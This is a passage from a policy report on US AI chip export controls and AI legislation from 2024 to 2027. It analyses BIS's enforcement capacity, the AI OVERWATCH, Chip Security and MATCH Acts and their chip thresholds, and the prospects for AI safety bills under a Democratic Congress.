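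Model weights do not fit that reasoning neatly, because people write and read source code, but no one can read billions of weights to learn what a developer thinks. A developer who publishes weights alongside a research paper would have a better claim than one who sells access to a secret model. ECRA adds another obstacle for the government. It does not let BIS control most material that IEEPA exempts, and IEEPA exempts "informational materials" such as publications and films. Whether that exemption covers weights is an open question. The restriction on Anthropic's models ended after 19 days, too soon for a court to settle these issues.

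### BIS's budget and staff

An agency's legal power is of limited use if it cannot check whether companies obey. Congress gave BIS $191 million in each of fiscal 2024 and 2025, and about $235 million for 2026. Stopgap funding for fiscal 2027 holds most agencies' programs at the 2026 level until December 11. The chips smuggled to China in 2024 were worth roughly 26 to 37 times BIS's budget that year, based on an estimate cited by supporters of the Chip Security Act.

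In 2024, BIS had fewer than 600 employees to write rules, decide license applications and investigate violations for every product it controls, from machine tools to chemicals. About a dozen of its officers worked abroad, and only one covered Australia and Southeast Asia, including Singapore and Malaysia.

Large penalties can make up for some of this. The civil penalty in ECRA's original text is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring a $1 million criminal fine and 20 years in prison. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $2 million on a $10 million shipment. The civil fine could reach $20 million, so smuggling loses money on average if the chance of having to pay is above:

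$2 million ÷ $20 million = 10 percent

A shell company in another country can close before BIS finds it, so the chance that a violator pays a penalty may be well below the chance that BIS discovers the violation.

A registry would need more staff, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. On Shavit's assumptions, about 23 inspectors could check enough chips worldwide to have a good chance of detecting training runs of 10^26 FLOP. It would be harder to keep the records accurate and get permission to inspect data centers abroad.

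### How long the measures lasted

The table counts days to December 7, 2026, for measures still in force.

| Measure | Form | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | Statute | August 13, 2018 | In force | 3,038 |
| First AI chip controls | BIS rule | October 7, 2022 | In force, with changes | 1,522 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 |
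| Diffusion Rule | BIS rule | January 15, 2025 (publication) | November 19, 2026 | 673 |
| Restriction on Anthropic's models | Export controls on one company | June 12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | 19 |

The figure for the Diffusion Rule is misleading because companies never had to meet most of its requirements. BIS announced 118 days after publication, and two days before most of the requirements were due to begin, that it would not enforce the rule.

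The 2022 controls have lasted more than four years but have changed a great deal. The original rule presumed denial of licenses for chips at or above a set TPP. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider sales to China of some chips with more than four times that TPP. A company that still needs a license under the 2022 system may now get a very different answer.

BIS issued both the 2022 rule and the Diffusion Rule under ECRA, without advance notice, and could have withdrawn either just as quickly, so legal form does not explain why only the 2022 rule survived. The rules differed mainly in whom they affected. The 2022 rule restricted China, which both parties regarded as a rival, while the Diffusion Rule also capped sales to about 120 other countries, including places where the new administration wanted American companies to build. The 2022 rule had also been in operation for more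 than two years when Trump returned to office, whereas the Diffusion Rule had been public for only a week and no company had yet organized its business around the caps.

A president can also use inherited controls in negotiations. Trump could trade H20 licenses for magnets and revenue only because a license requirement existed. This gives a president a reason to keep restrictions he might not have created, and to relax them one deal at a time.

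The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so with only a signature. By contrast, the Chinese supercomputing organizations that the first Trump administration added to the Entity List in 2019 stayed there under Biden and into Trump's second term. Restrictions on Chinese buyers have so far survived changes of party better than requirements for American AI companies, though this is based on only two changes of president.

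Statutes can lapse, as the Defense Production Act did for weeks in 2025 and the previous export law did in 1994. The current export law, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass a new law to take back the powers it grants, and the president could veto that law.

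## 2026: three chip bills reach the final defense bill

On December 8, 2026, House Republicans released their final text of the defense bill for fiscal 2027. It contained three bills on chip exports: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act from that year's defense bill. The Senate released a different version of the 2027 bill within hours of the House, and by December 9 neither chamber had voted on its own version.

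### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who had sponsored GAIN, introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in May 2026 with two more senators from each party. The details below come from that version, but negotiators later changed at least one of its time limits.

The bill divides AI chips into two classes. BIS could license sales of "covered" chips to a country of concern under strict conditions, but it would have to deny every license application for the more powerful "restricted" chips. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state could add others under an American arms embargo. As under the 2023 chip rule, the license requirement would depend on a company's ownership as well as its location.

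For covered chips, the process would work like this:

1. Every existing license to sell them to a country of concern ends when the bill becomes law.
2. BIS rejects each new application within one business day. This temporary ban lasts until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".
3. BIS can then approve individual sales, but only after giving one committee in each chamber at least 30 days' notice, with a copy of the application and the proposed license. Notices sent between July 10 and September 7, around Congress's summer break, require 60 days.

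The strategy must address the argument that Sacks and Fedasiuk had over GAIN. Commerce would have to determine whether China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips, and estimate how many AI chips China can make. But the bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s to China could submit it quickly and end the temporary ban within weeks, while one that opposed the sales could delay it to keep the ban in place.

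With each notice, BIS would also have to certify that the buyer will not help a foreign military or intelligence service, that Americans will not go short of chips or memory, and that the sale will not harm national security. The sale must also not harm America's lead in total computing power. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 10 million H200s and China has 1 million. Selling China another 100,000 would reduce the American advantage from 10 to 1 to about 9.1 to 1. On a strict reading, BIS could never approve such a sale, because every chip sold to China shrinks the lead. BIS would have to decide how much shrinkage counts as harm. A judge would be unlikely to overrule the agency, because the bill would become part of ECRA, which shields most BIS decisions from court review.

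The notice would give Congress information and 30 days to act, but no new power to block a license. To stop a proposed sale, members would have to pass an ordinary law in that time and probably override a veto. The notice would mostly help them by letting them embarrass the administration before the chips shipped.

The bill would also let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centers in most countries without some of the licenses they now need. The conditions closely follow those in the November 2025 version of GAIN, but the new bill adds customer checks and a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing.

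### How the bill classifies the H20, H200 and B200

A chip designed or marketed for data centers is covered if BIS already lists it as a controlled AI chip, or if it meets any of these tests:

- Its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800.
- Its TPP is at least 2,400 and its performance density is at least 1.6.
- Its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 3.2.
- Its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, its connections to other chips carry at least 1,100, or the two add up to at least 1,700.

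A covered chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. A chip that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, is restricted if it meets any of the first three tests in the list.

NVIDIA's B200, one of its Blackwell chips, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives:

4,500 × 8 bits = a TPP of 36,000

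The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a chip area of 814 square millimeters:

15,832 ÷ 814 = a performance density of about 19.4

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | Not needed | 8,000 | Restricted |

As under GAIN, the H20 does not meet the TPP-based tests but is covered because of its memory bandwidth. The H200 is covered by a wide margin but falls just short of the density limit for restricted chips. The B200's TPP alone makes it restricted.

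A chip's launch date would matter as much as its performance. If NVIDIA cut a B200 in half and launched it in 2027 as a new product for China, the chip would have a TPP of 18,000, only 14 percent more than the H200. It would still be restricted because it was new and its TPP was above 4,800. NVIDIA could ask to sell China its old H200s but could not replace them with a new chip of similar performance. This would close the loophole that produced the A800 and H800. A smaller loophole would remain because the tests for restricted chips ignore memory bandwidth. A new chip with the H20's performance would be covered but not restricted, however fast its memory was.

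The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales uses the same 21,000 limit as the point where case-by-case review ends. The bill would make that limit a legal maximum that BIS could not raise on its own until a set period had passed.

### How long the ban on the strongest chips would last

In the May text, the ban on restricted chips has no end date, but BIS could start changing the thresholds 24 months after Commerce submits its strategy. A change would need a majority vote of the committee of agencies that reviews export licenses, an updated strategy and 30 days of consultation with Congress, and it must not harm national security. The agencies could end the ban for a particular chip by raising the thresholds above it.

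*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article republished by Senator Jim Banks' office, reports that a July version cut the ban on chips such as Blackwells from two years to 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes the December measure as a ban of "at least 18 months". Both descriptions fit a shorter wait before BIS can change the thresholds, rather than a ban that expires automatically.

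The six-month difference could decide which president gets to relax the ban. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. With a 24-month wait, Commerce would have to submit the strategy by January 20, 2027, for his administration to be able to raise the limit. If the wait is 18 months and also starts when Commerce submits the strategy, the deadline would be July 20, 2027.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

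The Chip Security Act deals with chips that buyers receive legally but then move elsewhere. Tom Cotton introduced the first version in 2025. In June 2026, Bill Huizenga offered a much longer and more flexible version as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | May 2025 Senate bill | June 2026 House amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year, with a report after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 |
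| What exporters must be able to check | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Accepted checks | Location verification by software, hardware or physical means | On-site audits, company attestations, timed signals or other reliable methods |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required from license holders | Left to Commerce to include in its rule |
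| Record of exported chips | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one, with information from more companies |
| Kill switches | Commerce must study ways to alter smuggled chips | The section does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | The section does not direct Commerce to cover them |
| Waiver | None | Available if Commerce makes three findings |

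If Trump signed the amendment into law on December 20, 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by July 18, 2027, publish a proposed rule by September 16, and issue the final requirement by December 20. The requirement would apply to AI chips exported to any country, though Commerce could impose different checks on different regions and companies. For example, it might require only occasional audits of a chip sent to France but regular location reports from the same chip sent to Malaysia.

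The timed signal works like the distance check that researchers have proposed for a chip registry. If a trusted server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. But the check cannot identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent the chip from a data center in Malaysia without affecting the result.

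American companies could often avoid technical checks. The amendment lets a company headquartered in the United States periodically state that all of its chips are accounted for, if Commerce is satisfied that the company securely controls, operates, repairs and disposes of them. Amazon or Microsoft could probably make such a statement about its own foreign data centers, but a reseller that ships chips to customers it doesn't know could not.

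### A record of exported chips

Huizenga's amendment keeps the optional record of exported chips from Cotton's 2025 Senate bill. It extends the duty to supply information for that record from license holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Commerce could, for example, ask NVIDIA for a shipment's serial numbers, the distributor for the buyer's name and the data center's security contractor for confirmation that the chips arrived.

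This is the closest Congress has come to chip registration, but both texts let Commerce choose whether to create the record. The record would cover only exports, so it would leave out chips held inside the United States. If Commerce did create it, comparing records from several companies would make false ones easier to spot. For example, Commerce could investigate if a distributor reported delivering 1,000 chips but an auditor found only 900.

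### Objections and the sponsors' answers

The technology industry opposed all three bills to varying degrees. Its most serious technical objection to the Chip Security Act was that a tool for tracking chips could also be used to attack them. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit.

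Cotton's bill gave that fear some basis because it directed Commerce to examine ways to change how illegally acquired chips work and to check what chips are computing. Huizenga's amendment drops both instructions. It also states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require kill switches, or features that disable chips outside a permitted area, or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. The section also does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks.

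Those assurances mean that this section does not order Commerce to require kill switches. They do not stop Commerce from requiring them under another power, and the amendment expressly preserves its other enforcement powers. For certainty, a company would need the text to say that Commerce "may not" require them.

Even a simple location check needs software that can respond to a server, and that software may have bugs. The amendment requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities and to prioritize cybersecurity when it later considers stronger mechanisms. Whether that is enough depends on the mechanism, since an on-site inventory adds no code to a chip, while a poorly designed tracking program could make thousands of chips vulnerable. NVIDIA announced optional software for checking chips' locations in December 2025, so it seems to believe that at least one version can be safe.

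Another worry was that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that the chip had backdoors. In the original bill's statement of purpose, the sponsors argued that reliable tracking could let the United States sell more chips to its partners with fewer delays. Huizenga's amendment calls for Commerce to recommend changes that would allow this but does not guarantee them, so a buyer in Malaysia, for example, would have to accept tracking without knowing whether licenses would become easier to get.

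CSIS had complained that an earlier draft did not address fake location signals. The amendment partly addresses this by letting Commerce require reports of tampering and spoofing. Starting two years after enactment, Commerce would also have to estimate what it would cost smugglers to defeat the checks on a large scale. Estimating the cost at that scale is useful because a fake signal that costs $50,000 to develop would deter someone smuggling one chip but add only $50 per chip for someone smuggling a thousand.

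The waiver addresses complaints about competition. Commerce could suspend the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days before the suspension. A waiver would be hard to justify while foreign chips were scarce, but much easier if Huawei began selling large numbers of them abroad.

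Others argued that chip controls did not belong in a defense bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave them out to avoid harming the AI chip industry. However, members rarely apply the principle of keeping unrelated measures out of defense bills consistently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also has separate divisions for water projects, forests and the State Department. A measure to keep military-grade computing power from China is closer to defense than those are.

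### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It would most affect ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chip-printing machines. Controls on finished chips are much less effective if Chinese factories can buy the equipment to make their own. American controls on equipment also lose much of their effect if foreign competitors can fill the orders.

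The bill therefore complements AI OVERWATCH, which limits how many American chips China can buy while it builds up its own production. It also depends more on foreign governments. Congress can tell BIS to refuse a license for a B200, but the Dutch government decides whether to license an ASML machine. Congress can only have the administration press the Dutch government or restrict the American parts and technology the machines rely on.

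### From committee to the Senate bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three bills with significant support from both parties. Huizenga turned to the defense bill, as he had in 2025, but the House left all three out of its version.

Supporters did better in the Senate, where by July 15 the bills were in the manager's amendment, the package of changes that also carried GAIN in 2025. According to the article that Banks's office republished, this was a sign of broad support among senior senators, and the administration had not stated a public position on the bills.

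On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Republicans could not reach cloture without Democratic votes. Democrats opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran, and some also objected to the bill's cost. These objections were unrelated to chips, but they also held up AI OVERWATCH, which was supposed to pass as part of the defense bill and had Democrats as half of its Senate sponsors.

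*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's criticism two days after news of the manager's amendment.

The House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 216 to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that most Democrats voted against it because of the war. House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements, before sending the defense bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes for that act. The defense bill is usually considered must-pass, but it had become so controversial that a chip measure might have been safer in another bill.

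In mid-October, the full Senate still had not passed its version of the defense bill, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. The lack of a Senate-passed bill gave the leaders of the two armed services committees even more influence than usual over the final text. Interest groups wrote to them directly, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

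NVIDIA and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or weaken the chip measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). White House opposition had helped defeat GAIN, so the companies had good reason to seek its support. Warren accused NVIDIA of putting profits ahead of national security and asked Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang would not take part in negotiations with China.

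### The Megaspeed inquiry

Suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore company behind the dispute over the November rule on rented chips, also changed the debate in Congress. American prosecutors were investigating whether it had helped smuggle NVIDIA products to China, and a federal indictment alleges that it helped divert AI technology there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The inquiry reached NVIDIA because Huang had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the relationship had affected NVIDIA's compliance with export law. Huang had resigned in November, but NVIDIA rehired him before he testified in the first week of December. Senators asked whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China, but their questioning did not establish that he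 had.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, led the public hearing. His committee handles export controls, and his approval allowed negotiators to add the three bills to the defense package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a December 3 Politico report that Scott had signaled his support for the first time. Cotton was planning to press for an investigation of NVIDIA even if it implicated Trump. In 2025, by contrast, Republican leaders gave way to White House objections to GAIN.

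Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, link the bills' momentum to the revelations about Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times gives more weight to Huang's testimony. The order of events favors the first account, at least for Scott. He approved the bills before he opened the hearing, so Huang's testimony cannot explain his decision to let them in, though it may have won over other members or discouraged them from objecting.

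### The final text and the split between the chambers

The House text of December 8 runs to more than 4,000 pages, and House leaders hoped for a vote that week. But the House and Senate had failed to agree on a compromise, and each introduced its own bill. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes a Politico report that calls this unprecedented. Early on December 9, it was unclear what had caused the split or how the chambers would resolve it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) also reports two competing versions.

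*Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reports that both chambers agreed to leave out one of Trump's priorities, formally renaming the Defense Department the Department of War. Republicans in each chamber had voted for the change earlier in the year. Trump's support was evidently not enough to keep the change in the bill, much as it had not been enough to secure preemption of state AI laws in 2025.

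The split makes the chip measures less secure than they would be in a conference committee's compromise, because neither chamber can amend such a compromise. The House text is a new bill, so senators could still change or remove the chip sections before passing it, and the House would then have to agree to the changes. Negotiators could also abandon both texts and write a third. As of December 9, Congress had not sent Trump any version to sign or veto.

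### What broke the deadlock

In late 2026, Republicans still controlled the White House and both chambers, and almost the same members held the seats as in 2025. The Democrats who had won in November would not take office until January. In Krehbiel's terms, the filibuster and veto pivots had barely moved, so elections do not explain why the bills advanced. Either the bills had become more acceptable or the people who could block them had changed their minds.

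The bills had become somewhat more acceptable. AI OVERWATCH got a shorter ban, and the Chip Security Act got longer deadlines, more ways to comply and a waiver. But those changes date from June and July, and the bills still needed Scott's approval in December. The changes may have made it easier for him to agree, but may not explain why he did so then.

More likely, opposition weakened at the points where a few people could stop the bills. NVIDIA was the best-placed opponent, and the Megaspeed inquiry made it politically risky for a senator to be seen protecting the company. The White House had also lost David Sacks, who led its campaign against GAIN. On November 19 the administration had tightened its own rules on Chinese companies' access to chips, which made it harder for officials to argue that new controls would needlessly hurt American business.

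This fits the presidential preference hypothesis reasonably well, since one bill stalled while the White House worked against it, and similar bills advanced once White House resistance was less visible. But the administration's silence in July does not prove that it stayed neutral in private. The evidence for Scott's role is firmer, because senior senators already supported the measures in July and only his approval as committee chairman was still missing. His power to withhold it is a form of gatekeeping that Krehbiel's model leaves out.

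### How much the executive could still decide

The bills would limit the president's power over the strongest chips much more than his power over the rest.

| Decision | Under ECRA today | Under the May and June 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| License a B200 for China | BIS may approve it | BIS must refuse |
| License an H200 for China | BIS may approve it | BIS must refuse until 14 days after the strategy, then may approve after notifying Congress |
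| Require location checks on exported chips | BIS may do so | Commerce must do so within a year, unless it grants a waiver |
| Keep a record of exported chips | BIS can probably do so | Commerce may do so |

Congress would take back the power to decide on B200 exports, which it delegated in 2018. A president could not trade access to Blackwell chips for magnets, investment or a share of revenue, at least until the agencies could raise the thresholds. He would keep most of his bargaining power over the H200 once Commerce had submitted its strategy. He would have to bargain more openly, because the committees would see the buyer, the quantity and the license conditions at least 30 days before BIS approved a sale. The May text would not stop him from continuing to collect the 25 percent payment.

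The Chip Security Act would require location checks, but Commerce would choose the methods. It could require regular signals from every chip in a high-risk country, or rely on audits and company statements if it were reluctant to go that far. ECRA's limits on court review would apply to the act too, so neither NVIDIA nor a group that wanted stricter checks could easily challenge those choices in court.

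BIS would also still set policy on rented chips. AI OVERWATCH would require a license to send a chip to a Chinese buyer, but not to rent the same chip to that buyer over the internet from a data center in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule covers some of those rentals, but a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

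## From January 2027: what a Democratic Congress and a Republican president can enact

A new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, with large Democratic majorities in both chambers and Donald Trump in the White House for two more years. Democrats can pass any bill they agree on in the House and need only a few Republican votes in the Senate. They can't override a veto in either chamber without Republicans, so most AI laws will need either Trump's signature or an unusual number of Republican votes.

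### The votes

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November. The Associated Press's *Democrats Win Control Of Both Chambers Of Congress* (2026) describes the victories in Texas and South Carolina, two of the most conservative states, as stunning. In the House, Democrats had won 260 seats by December 5, with runoffs still to come in two Louisiana districts. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill needs if every member attends and every Democrat supports it.

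| Step | Congress elected in 2024 | Congress elected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House passage (218 votes) | 3 | None |
| House override (290 votes) | 75 | 28 to 30 |
| Senate cloture (60 votes) | 13 | 4 |
| Senate passage (51 votes) | 4 | None |
| Senate override (67 votes) | 20 | 11 |

An override looks harder in the Senate, where it needs votes from a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where it needs about a sixth. In Krehbiel's terms, the election moved both the filibuster pivot and the veto pivot. A bill Trump is willing to sign depends on the fourth most willing Republican senator, while one he isn't willing to sign depends on the eleventh.

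However, Democrats may not vote together. Eight of the nine Senate seats they gained are in states that Trump won in 2024, and for each Democrat who opposes a bill, its sponsors need one more Republican vote. Chip controls start from a better position than other AI bills. Three Republican sponsors of the November 2025 version of the GAIN AI Act (Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick) will still be in the Senate, so a similar bill would start one vote short of cloture.

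Committee leadership may matter as much as the seat count, since a few leaders decided what happened to the chip bills in 2025 and 2026. Elizabeth Warren, who sponsored both GAIN and the AI OVERWATCH Act, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Maria Cantwell, who helped remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in place of Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor.

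### Bills on AI developers

Sponsors of pending bills will have to introduce them again in the new Congress.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed AI safety bill with sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its main requirements, listed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), are model cards (public descriptions of what a model does and how its developer tested it), risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. They vary with the developer's size. The bill went to two House committees, according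 to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and neither sent it to the floor.

After the election, Trahan's office described more demanding plans. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that she will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. She also wants a law clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems cause harm. An ordinary auditor might check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, while an evaluator with a fixed standard could find that the plan was too weak.

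The government would learn little about who owns AI chips from either approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, comes closer because it covers models based on the compute used to train them. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

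A company could reach the threshold in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, with this many H200s running at 40 percent of their dense 16-bit peak:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 chips

The Energy Department would mostly have to rely on developers to report such runs. If a company with 40,000 chips reported nothing, officials would have no independent record showing that it had enough hardware for one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would therefore be easier to enforce with a chip registry, but it does not create one.

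### Data centers and a pause

Many voters who had no opinion about export controls came to care about AI policy because of their electricity bills. Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, said two days after the election that protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers would be among his priorities. On December 3, Broadband Breakfast reported that Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one "mega" data center bill.

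If the part on secrecy made operators disclose how much power each site can draw, anyone could estimate the number of chips inside. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 100-megawatt data center could power about 100,000. The estimate would be crude, because some data centers run no AI and newer chips draw more power. Still, a bill written for electricity customers could reveal more about domestic compute than any of the AI safety bills, without members having to vote for anything called a registry.

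Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wants Congress to go much further. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he declares a national emergency over AI, though this has no legal force because only the president can trigger emergency powers. He also calls on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated, industry-wide pause. She expected narrower restraints, such as product liability and stronger export controls.

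A pause would depend on compute policy more than any of the other proposals would. Officials would need to know where the large clusters were and whether their owners were training models on them, which Shavit's chip inspections were meant to reveal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global", which he thought unlikely. He preferred to slow development in democracies while using chip export controls, among other measures, to slow China. On that view, a slowdown at home makes strict export controls more important.

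None of these proposals would register individual chips held in the United States, so the new majority has no obvious bill for a domestic registry.

### The split over preemption

Democrats disagree about how much state AI law to give up in exchange for a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, which later developed into the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group of Democrats that favored compromise and another that wanted sweeping rules.

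The July bill narrowed the preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, had been concerned about the draft but called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned for GAIN, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

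The election probably made this harder to settle. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, notes that Democrats also won most of the races for governor and predicts a sharp increase in both state and federal legislation. Companies that expect more state laws have more reason to want preemption, and Democrats who have just won control of a state have more to lose from it.

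Broadening preemption helps a safety bill only if it gains more Republican votes than it loses Democratic ones. Suppose a bill with narrow preemption has all 56 Democrats and needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If its sponsors broaden the preemption to win those four and lose ten Democrats, they need 14 Republicans. An industry-friendly version could easily lose more Democrats than it gains Republicans.

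Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, according to Reuters. On November 6 he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing the technology, but gave no details. He still wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, which Democrats could offer in exchange for mandatory rules.

### Who would write the law

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to the floor of either chamber, so one group of informed members handled the subject from start to finish.

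AI bills now pass through many committees. The FRONTIER Act alone went to two in the House, chip exports belong to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, and the defense committees have their own interests. A joint committee could settle conflicts among bills before they reached the floor, but it would take work away from chairs who have waited years for their positions. If it covered chips, Warren would soon lose part of her new power over export controls. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a mixed precedent because it promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

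In the House, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas, so it does not threaten any committee's jurisdiction. Its members could still help win Republican votes for a compromise.

### Attachment to a must-pass bill

The annual defense bill remains the best vehicle for chip controls. In 2025 White House officials lobbied Republican leaders against the GAIN AI Act, and it was left out of the final text. From January 2027, Democrats will lead the negotiations in both chambers, so Trump will find it much harder to stop a provision by lobbying congressional leaders and may have to veto the whole bill.

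Trump has vetoed an annual defense bill before, in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. The House voted 322–87 to override the veto, and the Senate voted 81–13. Many Republicans who would not have defied him over internet law voted to override because they wanted to save the defense bill.

This route works if Democrats are willing to risk the defense bill for the AI provision and at least four Republican senators accept the package. The first condition is uncertain after the defense bill's troubles in 2026. The route is also slow, because Congress usually finishes the defense bill in December and a provision that misses the current bill might have to wait a year.

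Spending bills offer earlier opportunities. Government funding expires on December 11, 2026, and another short extension would set a new deadline early in 2027 that the new majority could use to bargain. The federal debt limit could give it another. In October, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) suggested that Republicans might raise the limit before January if they lost either chamber, to keep Democrats from extracting concessions. An AI bill would have to compete for a place in such a deal with other Democratic priorities, such as health care and taxes.

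### A trade of preemption for safety duties

A negotiated law would give Democrats testing, audits and perhaps liability rules, and give Trump and the industry one national standard on some subjects. The FRONTIER Act is the obvious starting point for negotiations.

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, made the boldest forecast on the morning after the election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He argues that Republicans will be more willing to defy Trump after heavy losses, that companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president, and that Trump may replace the advisers who misjudged public opinion.

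Hashim is probably right that the bill could win four Republican votes. His timetable and his view of Trump are less convincing. Congress took more than a year to agree on the CHIPS Act, even though that law gave out subsidies, and this bill would impose requirements on some of the world's richest companies. Trump would also have to accept mandatory approval of AI models, which he rejected in his June 2026 order. A law that required audits and incident reports but not government approval seems easier for him to sign.

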